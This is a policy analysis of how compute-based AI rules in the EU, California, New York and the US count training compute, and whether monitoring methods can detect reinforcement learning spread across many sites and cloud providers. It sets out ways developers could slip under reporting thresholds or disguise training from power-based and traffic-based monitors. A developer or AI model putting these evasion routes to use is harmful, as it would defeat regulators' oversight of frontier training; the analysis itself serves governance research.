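The Commission puts an H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second. At 35% of peak, the top of Epoch AI's range for pretraining, 10,000 H100s would perform about 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. At 10%, a plausible figure for reinforcement learning, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴. To reach the EU threshold in 30 days, a developer would need about 11,000 chips running at 35% of peak, or about 39,000 at 10%.

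The Commission also counts computing done after pretraining, including after release. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later uses 3 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. The Commission treats this as one model with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The notification must give the estimated amount of computing, which should be accurate to within 30%, and explain how the company estimated it. The guidelines don't list the location of the computing among the notification's contents. However, providers must also protect the model's "physical infrastructure", which presumably includes every site holding the weights.

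California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Rollouts make up most of the computation in many reinforcement-learning runs, so excluding them would be a strained reading, but California has no detailed list like the Commission's.

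| Computing | EU total | California total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Weight updates in reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Rollouts, including discarded ones | Count unless public | Probably count |
| Other synthetic data | Counts unless public | Not specified |
| Training a model to score answers | Doesn't count | Not specified |
| Answering customers | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

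New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, so New York will probably count the same compute as California.

The location of the computing can't take a model below any of these thresholds, but it may affect whether anyone notices a false compute total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU threshold relies on developers' self-reported figures, which no regulator has an independent technical way to verify.

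### Clusters defined by place and wiring

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, is the clearest example of a rule that depended on where the machines were. It let the government require reports on models that met one test and computing clusters that met another. For most models, the test was more than 10²⁶ operations in training. A cluster was covered if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" (directly or through other machines), and together had a maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). Owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

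Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at the Commission's figure for the chip's speed, or about half as many at its 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. The order didn't specify which speed to use.

Suppose a developer had 160,000 H100s, split equally between four regions. Together they would exceed 10²⁰ operations per second at either speed, but each site of 40,000 would fall below it, so none would have been a reportable cluster. If the developer had a fifth site large enough to qualify, only that site would have been reportable. The links between regions would also have failed the network test, since rollout workers can manage with 10 Gbps or less.

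The model test would still have covered the developer, because the 160,000 chips, running at 10% of their 16-bit peak speed, would pass 10²⁶ operations in about ten and a half weeks. An American company that split up its machines would therefore have avoided reporting the clusters but would still have had to report the model.

Foreign customers of American cloud companies could have avoided being reported more easily. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report when a foreign person used their services to train a sufficiently large model. Until the department chose other criteria, a model counted only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster in a single data centre that met the capacity and network requirements. A foreign developer that rented the four regions would have exceeded the operations threshold without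 meeting the single-data-centre condition.

Less than a year later, the Commerce Department proposed to drop the requirement for a single data centre. Its draft reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) covered any machines with the same total capacity that were connected at more than 300 Gbit/s. Two campuses joined by a link as fast as Internet2's might then have counted as one cluster, although lawyers could have argued about whether a line between cities is "data center networking". The revision dealt with pretraining across sites, the problem that engineers were then discussing, but it would still have excluded remote rollout workers used for reinforcement learning over slow links.

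The draft defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. But it applied the 10²⁶ threshold to a "training run" and did not say to add successive runs together. A developer that pretrained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then spent 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning might have argued that neither run was reportable, whereas under California's law the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁶. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. Each quarter, they would have reported their planned activities for the next six months, including those of their foreign branches.

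The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. He did so through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

Other areas of policy still use site-based definitions. The White House's 2025 order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI training or inference. Developers benefit from meeting this definition, so the order gives them a small reason to build one large site instead of several that fall short of 100 megawatts.

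### Following chips and customers

American export controls apply to a chip based on its performance and destination. Ansari traces the current system to the October 2022 and October 2023 restrictions on sales to China, which define the restricted chips by their performance. Dividing an order between ten buildings doesn't change whether each chip needs a licence. Distribution therefore affects these controls less than it would affect a rule about clusters, at least on paper.

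Export controls work less well once a chip has left the seller. According to Ansari, the controls themselves provide no means of checking how a buyer uses a chip, spotting its diversion through a third country, or stopping a restricted company from pooling weaker chips. Reinforcement learning makes weaker chips more useful, because rollout workers don't need fast links to one another. It also makes arithmetic speed a poorer measure of a chip's value, since decode depends mainly on memory. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began case-by-case reviews of some applications to sell China chips about as powerful as the H200, with limits on both memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed.

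A restricted company can also leave the chips abroad and use them over the internet, so no chip crosses a border when the work starts. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department clear authority to control this kind of access. For distributed reinforcement learning, the remote-access gap matters more than the one about data-centre size, because rollout workers are designed to be used remotely.

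Customer checks are meant to let a government find out who is renting computing power. Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of those customers' payments and internet addresses. Ansari wrongly describes the order as having imposed the identity checks itself. The department proposed the rules in January 2024 but hadn't finalised them when Trump revoked the order. Even if the rules had taken full effect, each cloud company would have known only its own part of a customer's work, so a developer that rented from three companies might not have stood out at any of them.

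The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to confirm their location. Such a check could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia was in China, but not that the chip was producing rollouts for a trainer in another country.

### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced models, began as part of a much broader draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released that draft in June 2026. It also covered workforce training and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on advanced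 models as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The bill's full name, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, suggests that its duties would apply to a model or its developer rather than to a data centre. An independent evaluator might then be able to request records for every site a developer uses, including rented ones. Much would depend on how the final text defines a covered developer, because evaluators can't examine a company that the regulator doesn't know about.

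### One model, several countries

A hypothetical case shows how differently the rules treat the same project. A Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that it trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A Canadian developer downloads them and continues training with reinforcement learning, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The developer's trainer is in Canada and performs 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Rented machines in Ohio, Finland and Malaysia generate the rollouts, using 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each site. The developer then sells the model in the EU and the United States.

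The rollouts use twice as much compute as the trainer, compared with 4.5 times as much in INTELLECT-2. Across all stages of training, the model used 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold and far below California's.

The developer's main duties in the EU arise from putting the model on the market there, so the Finnish site does not affect them. These provisions would not cover a company that generated all its rollouts in Finland but sold the model only in Canada, but they do cover a company with no machines in Europe if it sells its model there.

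A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Here that threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The trainer alone uses less than this, but the trainer and rollouts together use 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the modification exceeds the threshold only if the rollouts count.

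The guidelines are unclear here. They use the broad total that includes private synthetic data to decide whether a model has systemic risk. For other models they count only computing "directly contributing to parameter updates". A rollout arguably contributes indirectly, because the trainer has to run the same text through the model again to compute the gradient. If rollouts are excluded on this reading, the developer isn't the new version's provider, even though the broad total puts the model above the systemic-risk threshold. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could avoid this odd result by finding that the model's capabilities had changed significantly.

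Not knowing the original figure could make things worse for the developer. If it can't find out or estimate how much computing the Chinese company used, the test falls to a third of 10²³, and the trainer's work alone is about 45 times that. With an open-weight model, though, an estimate is often possible: multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. (For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for each token count.)

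If the developer is the provider, it must document its changes, publish a summary of its training data, adopt a copyright policy and appoint a representative in the EU. If the total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, it must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The Chinese company remains responsible for the original model if it made the weights available in the EU. Because that model is below the threshold, a genuinely open licence would exempt the company from most of the paperwork, but not from the copyright policy or the data summary. Renting out machines does not by itself make the three cloud companies providers.

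If every figure were twenty times larger, the original model would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would already have systemic risk under the Act, and the broad count would clearly apply. The modification would have used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a third of the original's compute (4 × 10²⁵ FLOP). The developer would therefore be the provider of a model with systemic risk and have the full set of duties.

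California's statute might still not cover the developer. The model's total computing is 2.1 × 10²⁶, more than twice the threshold of 10²⁶. But the statute defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing on the model to meet the threshold, and the Canadian company itself used only 9 × 10²⁵. If a court counted only the developer's own computing, even the largest modifications of open models could fall outside the statute until a single developer's contribution passed 10²⁶.

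| Rule | Model of 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Model of 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unclear whether the developer is a provider | Developer has systemic-risk duties |
| California's SB 53 | No duties | Possibly no duties, because the developer used only 9 × 10²⁵ itself |
| New York's RAISE Act | No duties | Probably the same as California |
| Order 14110's planned cloud reports (revoked) | No report | No report unless one US site met the cluster test and counted as the place of training |
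| US export controls | Chip sellers may need licences | The same |

Export controls mainly concern whoever supplied the chips to the site in Malaysia, not the developer renting them. A remote-access law could change this if the developer were from a restricted country, but it probably wouldn't target a Canadian company. If Congress required location checks, the checks would show that the chips were in Malaysia, where they are supposed to be.

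CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares rules up to June 2026, finds that countries and American states still disagree on key definitions and on which developers to cover. A company working in several jurisdictions may therefore have to keep different compute totals for the same model.

### Ord's argument about inference

All these training thresholds are based on the assumption that the compute used to train a model is a fair guide to what it can do. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that reasoning models weaken this assumption. The effect depends on whether developers use the extra inference to answer users or to train the next model.

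A model that reasons for longer before answering can perform like one trained with much more compute. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with about 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP. Its training compute would be below every threshold in enacted law, even though it would have the abilities of a model above all of them.

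Doing this occasionally takes little compute. If a model with 100 billion parameters normally writes 1,000 tokens, ten thousand times as much is 10 million tokens, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations before the extra computation for handling long texts. One H100 at 10% of its peak speed would need less than six hours. A small site with 24 H100s could produce about a hundred such answers a day, running most of the reasoning as parallel attempts.

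Ord sees two further consequences for regulators. Inference for users is easy to spread between sites, so tracking the largest data centres becomes a less reliable way to find the leading models. Governments would also lose some of the bargaining power they get from approving large power plants, because developers would have less need for so much electricity at one site.

Adding inference to the threshold wouldn't be simple. The present rules are meant to identify dangerous models, but if inference counted, whether a model crossed the threshold would depend on how each customer used it. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold instead, to 10²⁶, because the computing used for leading models has grown quickly.

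The substitution has limits. Ord acknowledges that many methods stop improving after a certain amount of inference, and that the gains are greatest where a program can check the answer, as in maths and coding. The developer also pays for every answer separately. A small site is enough to produce a hundred difficult solutions, but serving millions of people at that level would require an enormous number of chips, so the large owners and cloud companies would matter again. The argument is therefore strongest for a few high-value tasks, which could include the ones that worry governments most.

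The EU total includes inference used during training, such as generating rollouts and private synthetic data. A developer that shifts compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning therefore still approaches the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, though more slowly per chip. Ord accepts that such training would reach the threshold, but he is concerned that a company could secretly improve a model inside the laboratory for a long time before releasing it, and that EU oversight would start only at release.

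The Commission's guidelines, published after Ord's essay, partly answer this point. Providers must estimate the total before a large pretraining run and may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The rules can also cover a model that a company uses only internally, if it is essential to a service the company sells or affects people's rights in the EU. Ord's objection still holds for a model that a company keeps entirely for research and does not plan to sell in Europe.

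Ord is most concerned about a cycle in which a model reasons at length, a new model learns to reach the same answers with less reasoning, and the process repeats with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Each version played 25,000 games using a search through possible moves, and the next version learned to predict the results of that search. Within three days it could beat an earlier program that had defeated one of the world's best players. Ord doesn't claim that the method will work as well for language models, but he thinks it could speed up progress sharply if it did.

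Under the EU's counting rules, the total for this cycle depends on how each round starts. If each round continues from the previous weights, all the earlier training stays in the total. If each round trains a fresh model on the old one's answers, the guidelines exclude the computing that trained the old model. Suppose a round uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private answers and 1 × 10²⁴ to train the new model. The total passes 10²⁵ in the second round if the weights are continued, but each fresh model counts as 6 × 10²⁴, even after ten rounds that together used 6 × 10²⁵. The Commission takes a broad view of what counts as the same model and might reject the lower count, but a developer could reasonably defend it by citing the exclusion.

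The Commission can designate a model below the training-compute threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *California SB 53* (2025) gives regulators no such power, but it includes the Legislature's finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

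## Analyses of whether oversight still works when the work is spread out

A law that adds up a model's computing across all its sites is useful only if somebody can check the total. Researchers disagree about how much harder it is to check when the work is distributed, partly because they are considering different developers.

### How few owners there are to watch

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that worries about distributed training are overstated, because a government would have only about a dozen companies to watch and could track their chip purchases. The article adds that the sites would still be too large to hide and connecting them would require large, easily noticed fibre projects.

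Rollouts don't need large sites or new fibre. About 24 H100s can run a very large model, and Composer 2's rollout clusters received new weights through an ordinary cloud storage service. The article acknowledges that reinforcement learning could remove the need for both.

The claim about owners is sounder, since five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But the length of the list depends on which models a government wants to track. The chips outside the five largest owners would have been enough for about 150 projects with 39,000 H100s each, enough to reach the EU's threshold in 30 days of reinforcement learning. If a threshold stays fixed while chips improve, many more organisations could cross it than the few that can train a model to rival the best.

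### Runs divided among cloud providers

Kryś and colleagues worry less about owners than about customers who divide a run among several cloud companies. They suggest that a provider might notice such a run from how much data its machines exchange and with which addresses, but think this would be difficult unless providers share information. Prime Intellect pretrained an earlier model, INTELLECT-1, over the internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

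Reinforcement learning sends new weights more often than that, but if the files pass through a storage service, the provider sees only that service's address, and many other customers use the same service. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that distributed training could undermine rules based on cluster size, and recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting.

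Kryś and colleagues also worry about peer-to-peer networks with no coordinator, because a government would have nobody it could order to stop the training. They wrote in 2025 that no training project was yet fully decentralised. INTELLECT-2 and the 14-Mac run each depended on a single trainer, so switching it off would have ended the training. Although reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pretraining, a run that depends on one trainer can be stopped more easily than a peer-to-peer run.

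### Staying behind the leaders and staying below a threshold

In Epoch AI's forecast, Jaime Sevilla predicts that decentralised projects won't catch up with the leading developers this decade. He also expects the largest companies to avoid training over the internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres. If he is right about both, the most capable models will keep coming from companies that governments already know.

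A decentralised training project can cross a legal compute threshold while remaining far behind the leading developers. The largest decentralised pretraining runs that Sevilla found used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the EU's threshold is about 17 times higher. At the twentyfold annual growth he measured, such a run would cross it in just under a year, around the end of 2026, and would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP about nine months later. Sevilla thinks growth at this rate could last three to six years. Even the low end of his estimate, a 50-fold increase in training compute per run, would pass the EU threshold.

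Sevilla accepts that decentralised projects limit which models a government can regulate if enforcement depends on finding large data centres. How much this matters depends on whether models well behind the frontier are dangerous. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models lag far enough behind and society has time to develop defences.

### Mueller's objection

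Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, doubts that AI is a separate thing to govern. In *It's just distributed computing*, he describes it as a general function of the world's networked computers, present in primitive forms since the 1950s. He argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* that no clear line separates governing AI from governing the whole digital economy. In his view, many current proposals either can't work or would centralise power so much that they could backfire on their supporters.

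The experiments with distributed rollouts give Mueller some support. Gaming cards generated ECHO-2's rollouts, and one of the Macs in Miahi's experiment was a laptop in everyday use. A rule that covered every machine able to produce a rollout would cover a large part of ordinary computing. But governments could monitor only large holdings of specialised chips and accept that they would miss small projects. Mueller's historical argument, that earlier kinds of computing raised the same problems, doesn't settle whether a particular monitoring tool works.

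### Finding sites and limiting their connections

Spreading the work across sites most clearly weakens oversight that relies on finding large buildings. Such a search can still find a large training site but would probably miss a small rollout site. Ansari points out that power records alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and in April 2026 he knew of no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power records.

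A different approach is to limit how fast data can move between small groups of chips. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups together couldn't easily train a large model. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this on two machines with two A100 chips each. Training sent about 2 GB per second between the machines, while answering text questions averaged about 10 KB per second. Image generation, the most demanding kind of inference they tried, peaked at about 700 KB per second. They proposed a limit of 1 MB per second.

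They also tried DiLoCo, with a merge every 500 steps. It cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each merge still caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB per second, which their monitor detected. Their software ran on machines the operator controlled, so a dishonest operator could easily have falsified the readings. They warn that the limit might not stop reinforcement learning, which they didn't test.

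Update sizes in earlier experiments suggest that a strictly enforced limit of 1 MB per second would seriously hinder training the largest models with remote rollouts, but would hardly affect small ones. At that rate, a 20 GB sparse update to a trillion-parameter model would take five and a half hours to send, so a developer that normally sends one every ten minutes would have to slow down drastically. The 108 MB updates that Miahi and Belilovsky sent for 7-billion-parameter models would take less than two minutes.

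Honest operators would need an exception to load a new model, since a 2 TB copy would take 23 days at that speed. That exception could also let through regular weight updates for reinforcement learning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that models could first pass through a server that the inspecting party trusts. The server could also record how often the weights change.

### Counting and locating chips

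A chip registry records who owns each advanced chip, and auditors check the entries. Spreading chips over many sites doesn't weaken the registry, because it adds up an owner's chips wherever they are. Its main gaps are that the owner may not be the user and that monitoring proposals generally leave out consumer hardware (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

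Location checks can show whether registered chips are where their owners say they are. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining these checks with chip registration. In the best-developed method, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

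Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without a connection faster than ordinary fibre. If congestion caused 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres, so the 1,000-kilometre limit is still correct but less precise.

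*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that several landmarks can narrow the area where a chip could be, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Regulators would need trusted servers fairly close to the chips. *AI compute governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that network congestion could cause frequent false alarms if a rule set a strict time limit. Satellite navigation is a poor substitute because operators can fake its signals, which often don't reach the inside of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

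Chip makers could add the check to existing chips through a firmware update, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found the signal method cheaper than the alternatives, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to use its own location tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips, as CBS News reports in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

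Location checks test each chip separately, so distributing the work across sites doesn't weaken them either. They suit export controls, which depend on the country a chip is in, but accuracy to within hundreds of kilometres may not identify the building. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, says the results could help regulators decide where to investigate. The results don't show what a chip is doing or for whom.

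### Cloud customer records

Cloud companies have better information about who uses the chips, and Ansari rates their billing and usage records as ready for governance use. He describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for the companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and give a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

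Running 39,000 H100s for 30 days uses about 28 million chip-hours. Suppose every provider gives a warning when a customer reaches half that amount, and a developer rents equally from four providers. Each provider records only 7 million chip-hours, so none gives a warning. The warnings still work if the developer spreads the work over one provider's regions, but spreading it over several providers defeats them unless the providers combine their records and check which accounts belong to the same customer.

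Identity checks are harder for inference than for training, as Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training*. Training customers tend to be large and rent for long periods, whereas inference customers send huge numbers of small, often automated requests. Rollouts are more like training, since a developer that keeps loading new weights usually needs whole machines and would appear in the chip-hour records. But those records could name an intermediary instead of the developer. Fireworks AI operated Composer 2's rollout workers, so the chips' owners may have known only Fireworks as their customer.

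American regulators have another reason to want such records. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to restricted technology, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

### Recognising training from physical signals

Several groups have tried to work out what chips are doing from their physical behaviour, without access to the model or its data. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings that Nvidia chips provide every second, including power, temperature and memory use, from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. They then trained a classifier to distinguish training from other work. The classifier relies on genuine readings, so a regulator would need hardware that stops the operator from altering them.

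In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200 chip. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks for five seconds at a time. Unlike inference, training includes a backward pass and a weight update. The update was the clearest sign of training, because it depends mainly on memory speed and so causes a short dip in power.

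Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre. In conventional large-scale training, the chips exchange gradients in step, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Their method tracks this rhythm even when its speed changes, and needs only two readings per second.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach. The operator declares what a chip will do, the inspecting party records the current during that work, and software then flags anything that differs from the recording. In a test on one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

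| Study | What it measured | Undisguised training | Hardest disguised case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in chip readings | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | At least 96% of five-minute recordings | 27% of five-minute recordings, 87% of runs within a day |
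| Kimpson | Current compared with declared work | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings |

The accuracy figures cover all kinds of work, while the other figures are detection rates for training. Kimpson's results are the best, but they come from one chip running a small model, and they depend on a clean reference recording. If the operator secretly trained a model while the inspecting party made that recording, the software could learn to treat training as normal and miss it later. In a small test, the most effective disguise from Kimpson and colleagues' simulation increased the computing needed to reach the same training result by 93%.

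Distribution makes the data-centre meter less effective. The rhythm in the power draw comes from many chips working in step, so it is fainter at a small site. On a single A100, it changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. False alarms also increase with the number of sites. At the simulation's target rate of 0.1% per site per day, a regulator watching 800 sites would get at least one false alarm on most days.

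A reinforcement-learning trainer may also be harder to recognise than a pretraining run. If it updates the weights once every ten minutes, most five-second recordings will contain no update, so a regulator would have to monitor power draw continuously. The trainer still makes many backward passes between updates, but none of these studies tested whether those passes would produce a recognisable pattern in a data centre's power draw.

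### Telling rollouts from answers to customers

The EU's rules count private rollouts towards a model's training total, but not answers to customers. Ansari writes that the EU threshold doesn't cover inference, which is true of inference for customers but not of rollouts. A regulator therefore has a legal reason to find out which of the two a site is producing, and the methods used to recognise training can't tell them apart.

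A rollout worker makes no backward passes and computes no weight updates, so even a perfect training detector would correctly classify it as doing inference. In INTELLECT-2, about 82% of the reinforcement-learning compute would have looked like ordinary inference. The high scores in the table are good evidence that regulators could find a trainer, but they don't show whether regulators could find the sites that supply it with rollouts. Kimpson's method might flag rollouts if they looked different from the declared service to customers, but the experiment didn't include any rollouts.

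The two kinds of work also use much of the same software. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a technical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that nearly everything written about fast inference concerns serving customers. Developers who adapt fast-inference methods for rollouts must also check that the methods don't change which answers the model tends to give. That check affects which methods they choose, but wouldn't necessarily change a site's power draw.

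Accounts of real training runs suggest some differences that a regulator could look for. The most promising is how often the weights change. They change every few minutes on Composer 2's rollout workers, but perhaps only every few weeks for a model that serves customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests detecting training by watching for changes to weights in memory, and estimates that the method would take less than three years to develop. This method could also identify rollout workers, because their stored weights change even though they don't compute the changes themselves.

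Such a check wouldn't need to read the whole model. If an update changes 1% of the weights, comparing 1,000 randomly chosen weights before and after would miss it about once in 23,000 times. In an 8-bit format, where Hu and colleagues found that only 0.07% of weights changed, the same check would miss about half the updates. Comparing 10,000 weights would reduce that to about one in 1,100. If the developer used LoRA, the check would have to include the adapter. Some legitimate services might also switch between customers' adapters many times an hour, so a change would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove that training had occurred.

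Other differences between rollouts and customer inference are less reliable signs. GRPO samples many answers to the same question, but so does a service that makes 64 attempts at a hard problem and returns the best one. Rollouts can keep chips steadily busy day and night, as can a large document-processing job. Rollout workers may send token probabilities and routing records back to the trainer, whereas customers usually need only text. An inspector would have to examine the traffic to see this difference.

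A single inspection could also mislead, since operators can switch chips between the two uses, as Cursor did. A company can also give an answer to a customer and later use the same answer for training, so a regulator would need to know what happened to the text after it left the chip.

### Records of what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. Devices on the cables would turn the data into hashes, short codes that change completely if anyone alters the original. The auditor would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. The auditor could later ask for the data behind a random sample of hashes and check that they match.

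*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, adds a secure room where computers would rerun the sampled work. If the declared model produced the recorded answer, the rerun should match it. Prime Intellect's TOPLOC checks did something similar for INTELLECT-2. This is good evidence that checking a sample of inference is practical, although those checks weren't built to withstand a hostile government.

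Even a very small sample of an operator's records would almost certainly include some of a large project's rollouts. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million rollouts. If an operator had passed them all off as customer queries and an auditor had checked one record in a million, the chance of missing every one would have been about 0.5%. But the auditor would also have to recognise a rollout. A question about the divisors of 360 could come from a training set or from a student. To find out, the auditor would have to trace the answer to a customer's account or to a trainer.

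When the trainer is at another site, the auditor needs records from there too. A reader of the draft asked whether the system would require a ban on training across data centres, since data leaving one site could go to an unmonitored one. The reader suggested monitoring every authorised site and requiring the hashes of data leaving one to match those of data arriving at another. For a run like Composer 2, the scheme would also have to cover the storage service between the sites. Each additional site requires more equipment and guards, and one unmonitored site leaves a gap in the record.

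The draft is an untested design that aims to keep the cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, and ideally below 1%. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds that 15 of 20 ways to govern inference already have a commercial technical basis, but rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and resident evaluators

Arms control offers a precedent for inspecting data centres. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile. Data centres are harder to inspect this way because weights and rollouts leave by cable. But inspectors can count the chips, check that monitoring devices are properly connected, and compare the operator's logs with its declarations.

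More sites mean more inspections, but inspectors could reduce the burden by visiting a random sample. If a tenth of 800 small sites were producing undeclared rollouts, visiting 40 at random would give about a 99% chance of reaching at least one of them. This works only for sites that the regulator knows about, and inspectors would still need logs to tell rollouts from ordinary customer use.

Whistleblowers could help with both problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes among its six layers of verification. Distributing the work does little to weaken these programmes, because the engineers who run a trainer have to know where its rollouts come from, even if the technicians at a rented site know only that the machines are busy. But a government can't count on anyone coming forward, especially in a small or secretive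 project.

Evaluators who work inside a developer could provide similar information more regularly. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

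The software that assigns work to a developer's machines has to list remote jobs as well as local ones. A resident evaluator who could read those lists would see which sites were producing rollouts, without having to infer it from power use or traffic. Few other tools could show this directly. However, these arrangements are voluntary, and how useful they are for checking compute totals depends on whether the evaluators can see job records and cloud bills. They also can't reveal a developer that nobody has identified.

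### Privacy, trade secrets and concentrated power

The records that best distinguish rollouts from answers served to customers are also among the most intrusive, because an operator has to reveal something about a customer to prove that an answer went to them. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not, and that the law in this area is underdeveloped. Power meters are much less intrusive, but they can't show who received the text.

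Detailed physical measurements can also reveal trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that reconstructed a model's design and weights from physical signals, and others that recovered users' text from records of which experts a model had used. A probe that takes millions of readings per second could expose far more than whether a chip is training a model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor records only the amount of traffic, which reveals little. The working draft proposes keeping confidential data inside the data centre and releasing only hashes and results that both sides had agreed on in advance. The operator would still have to trust that the secure room had no leaks.

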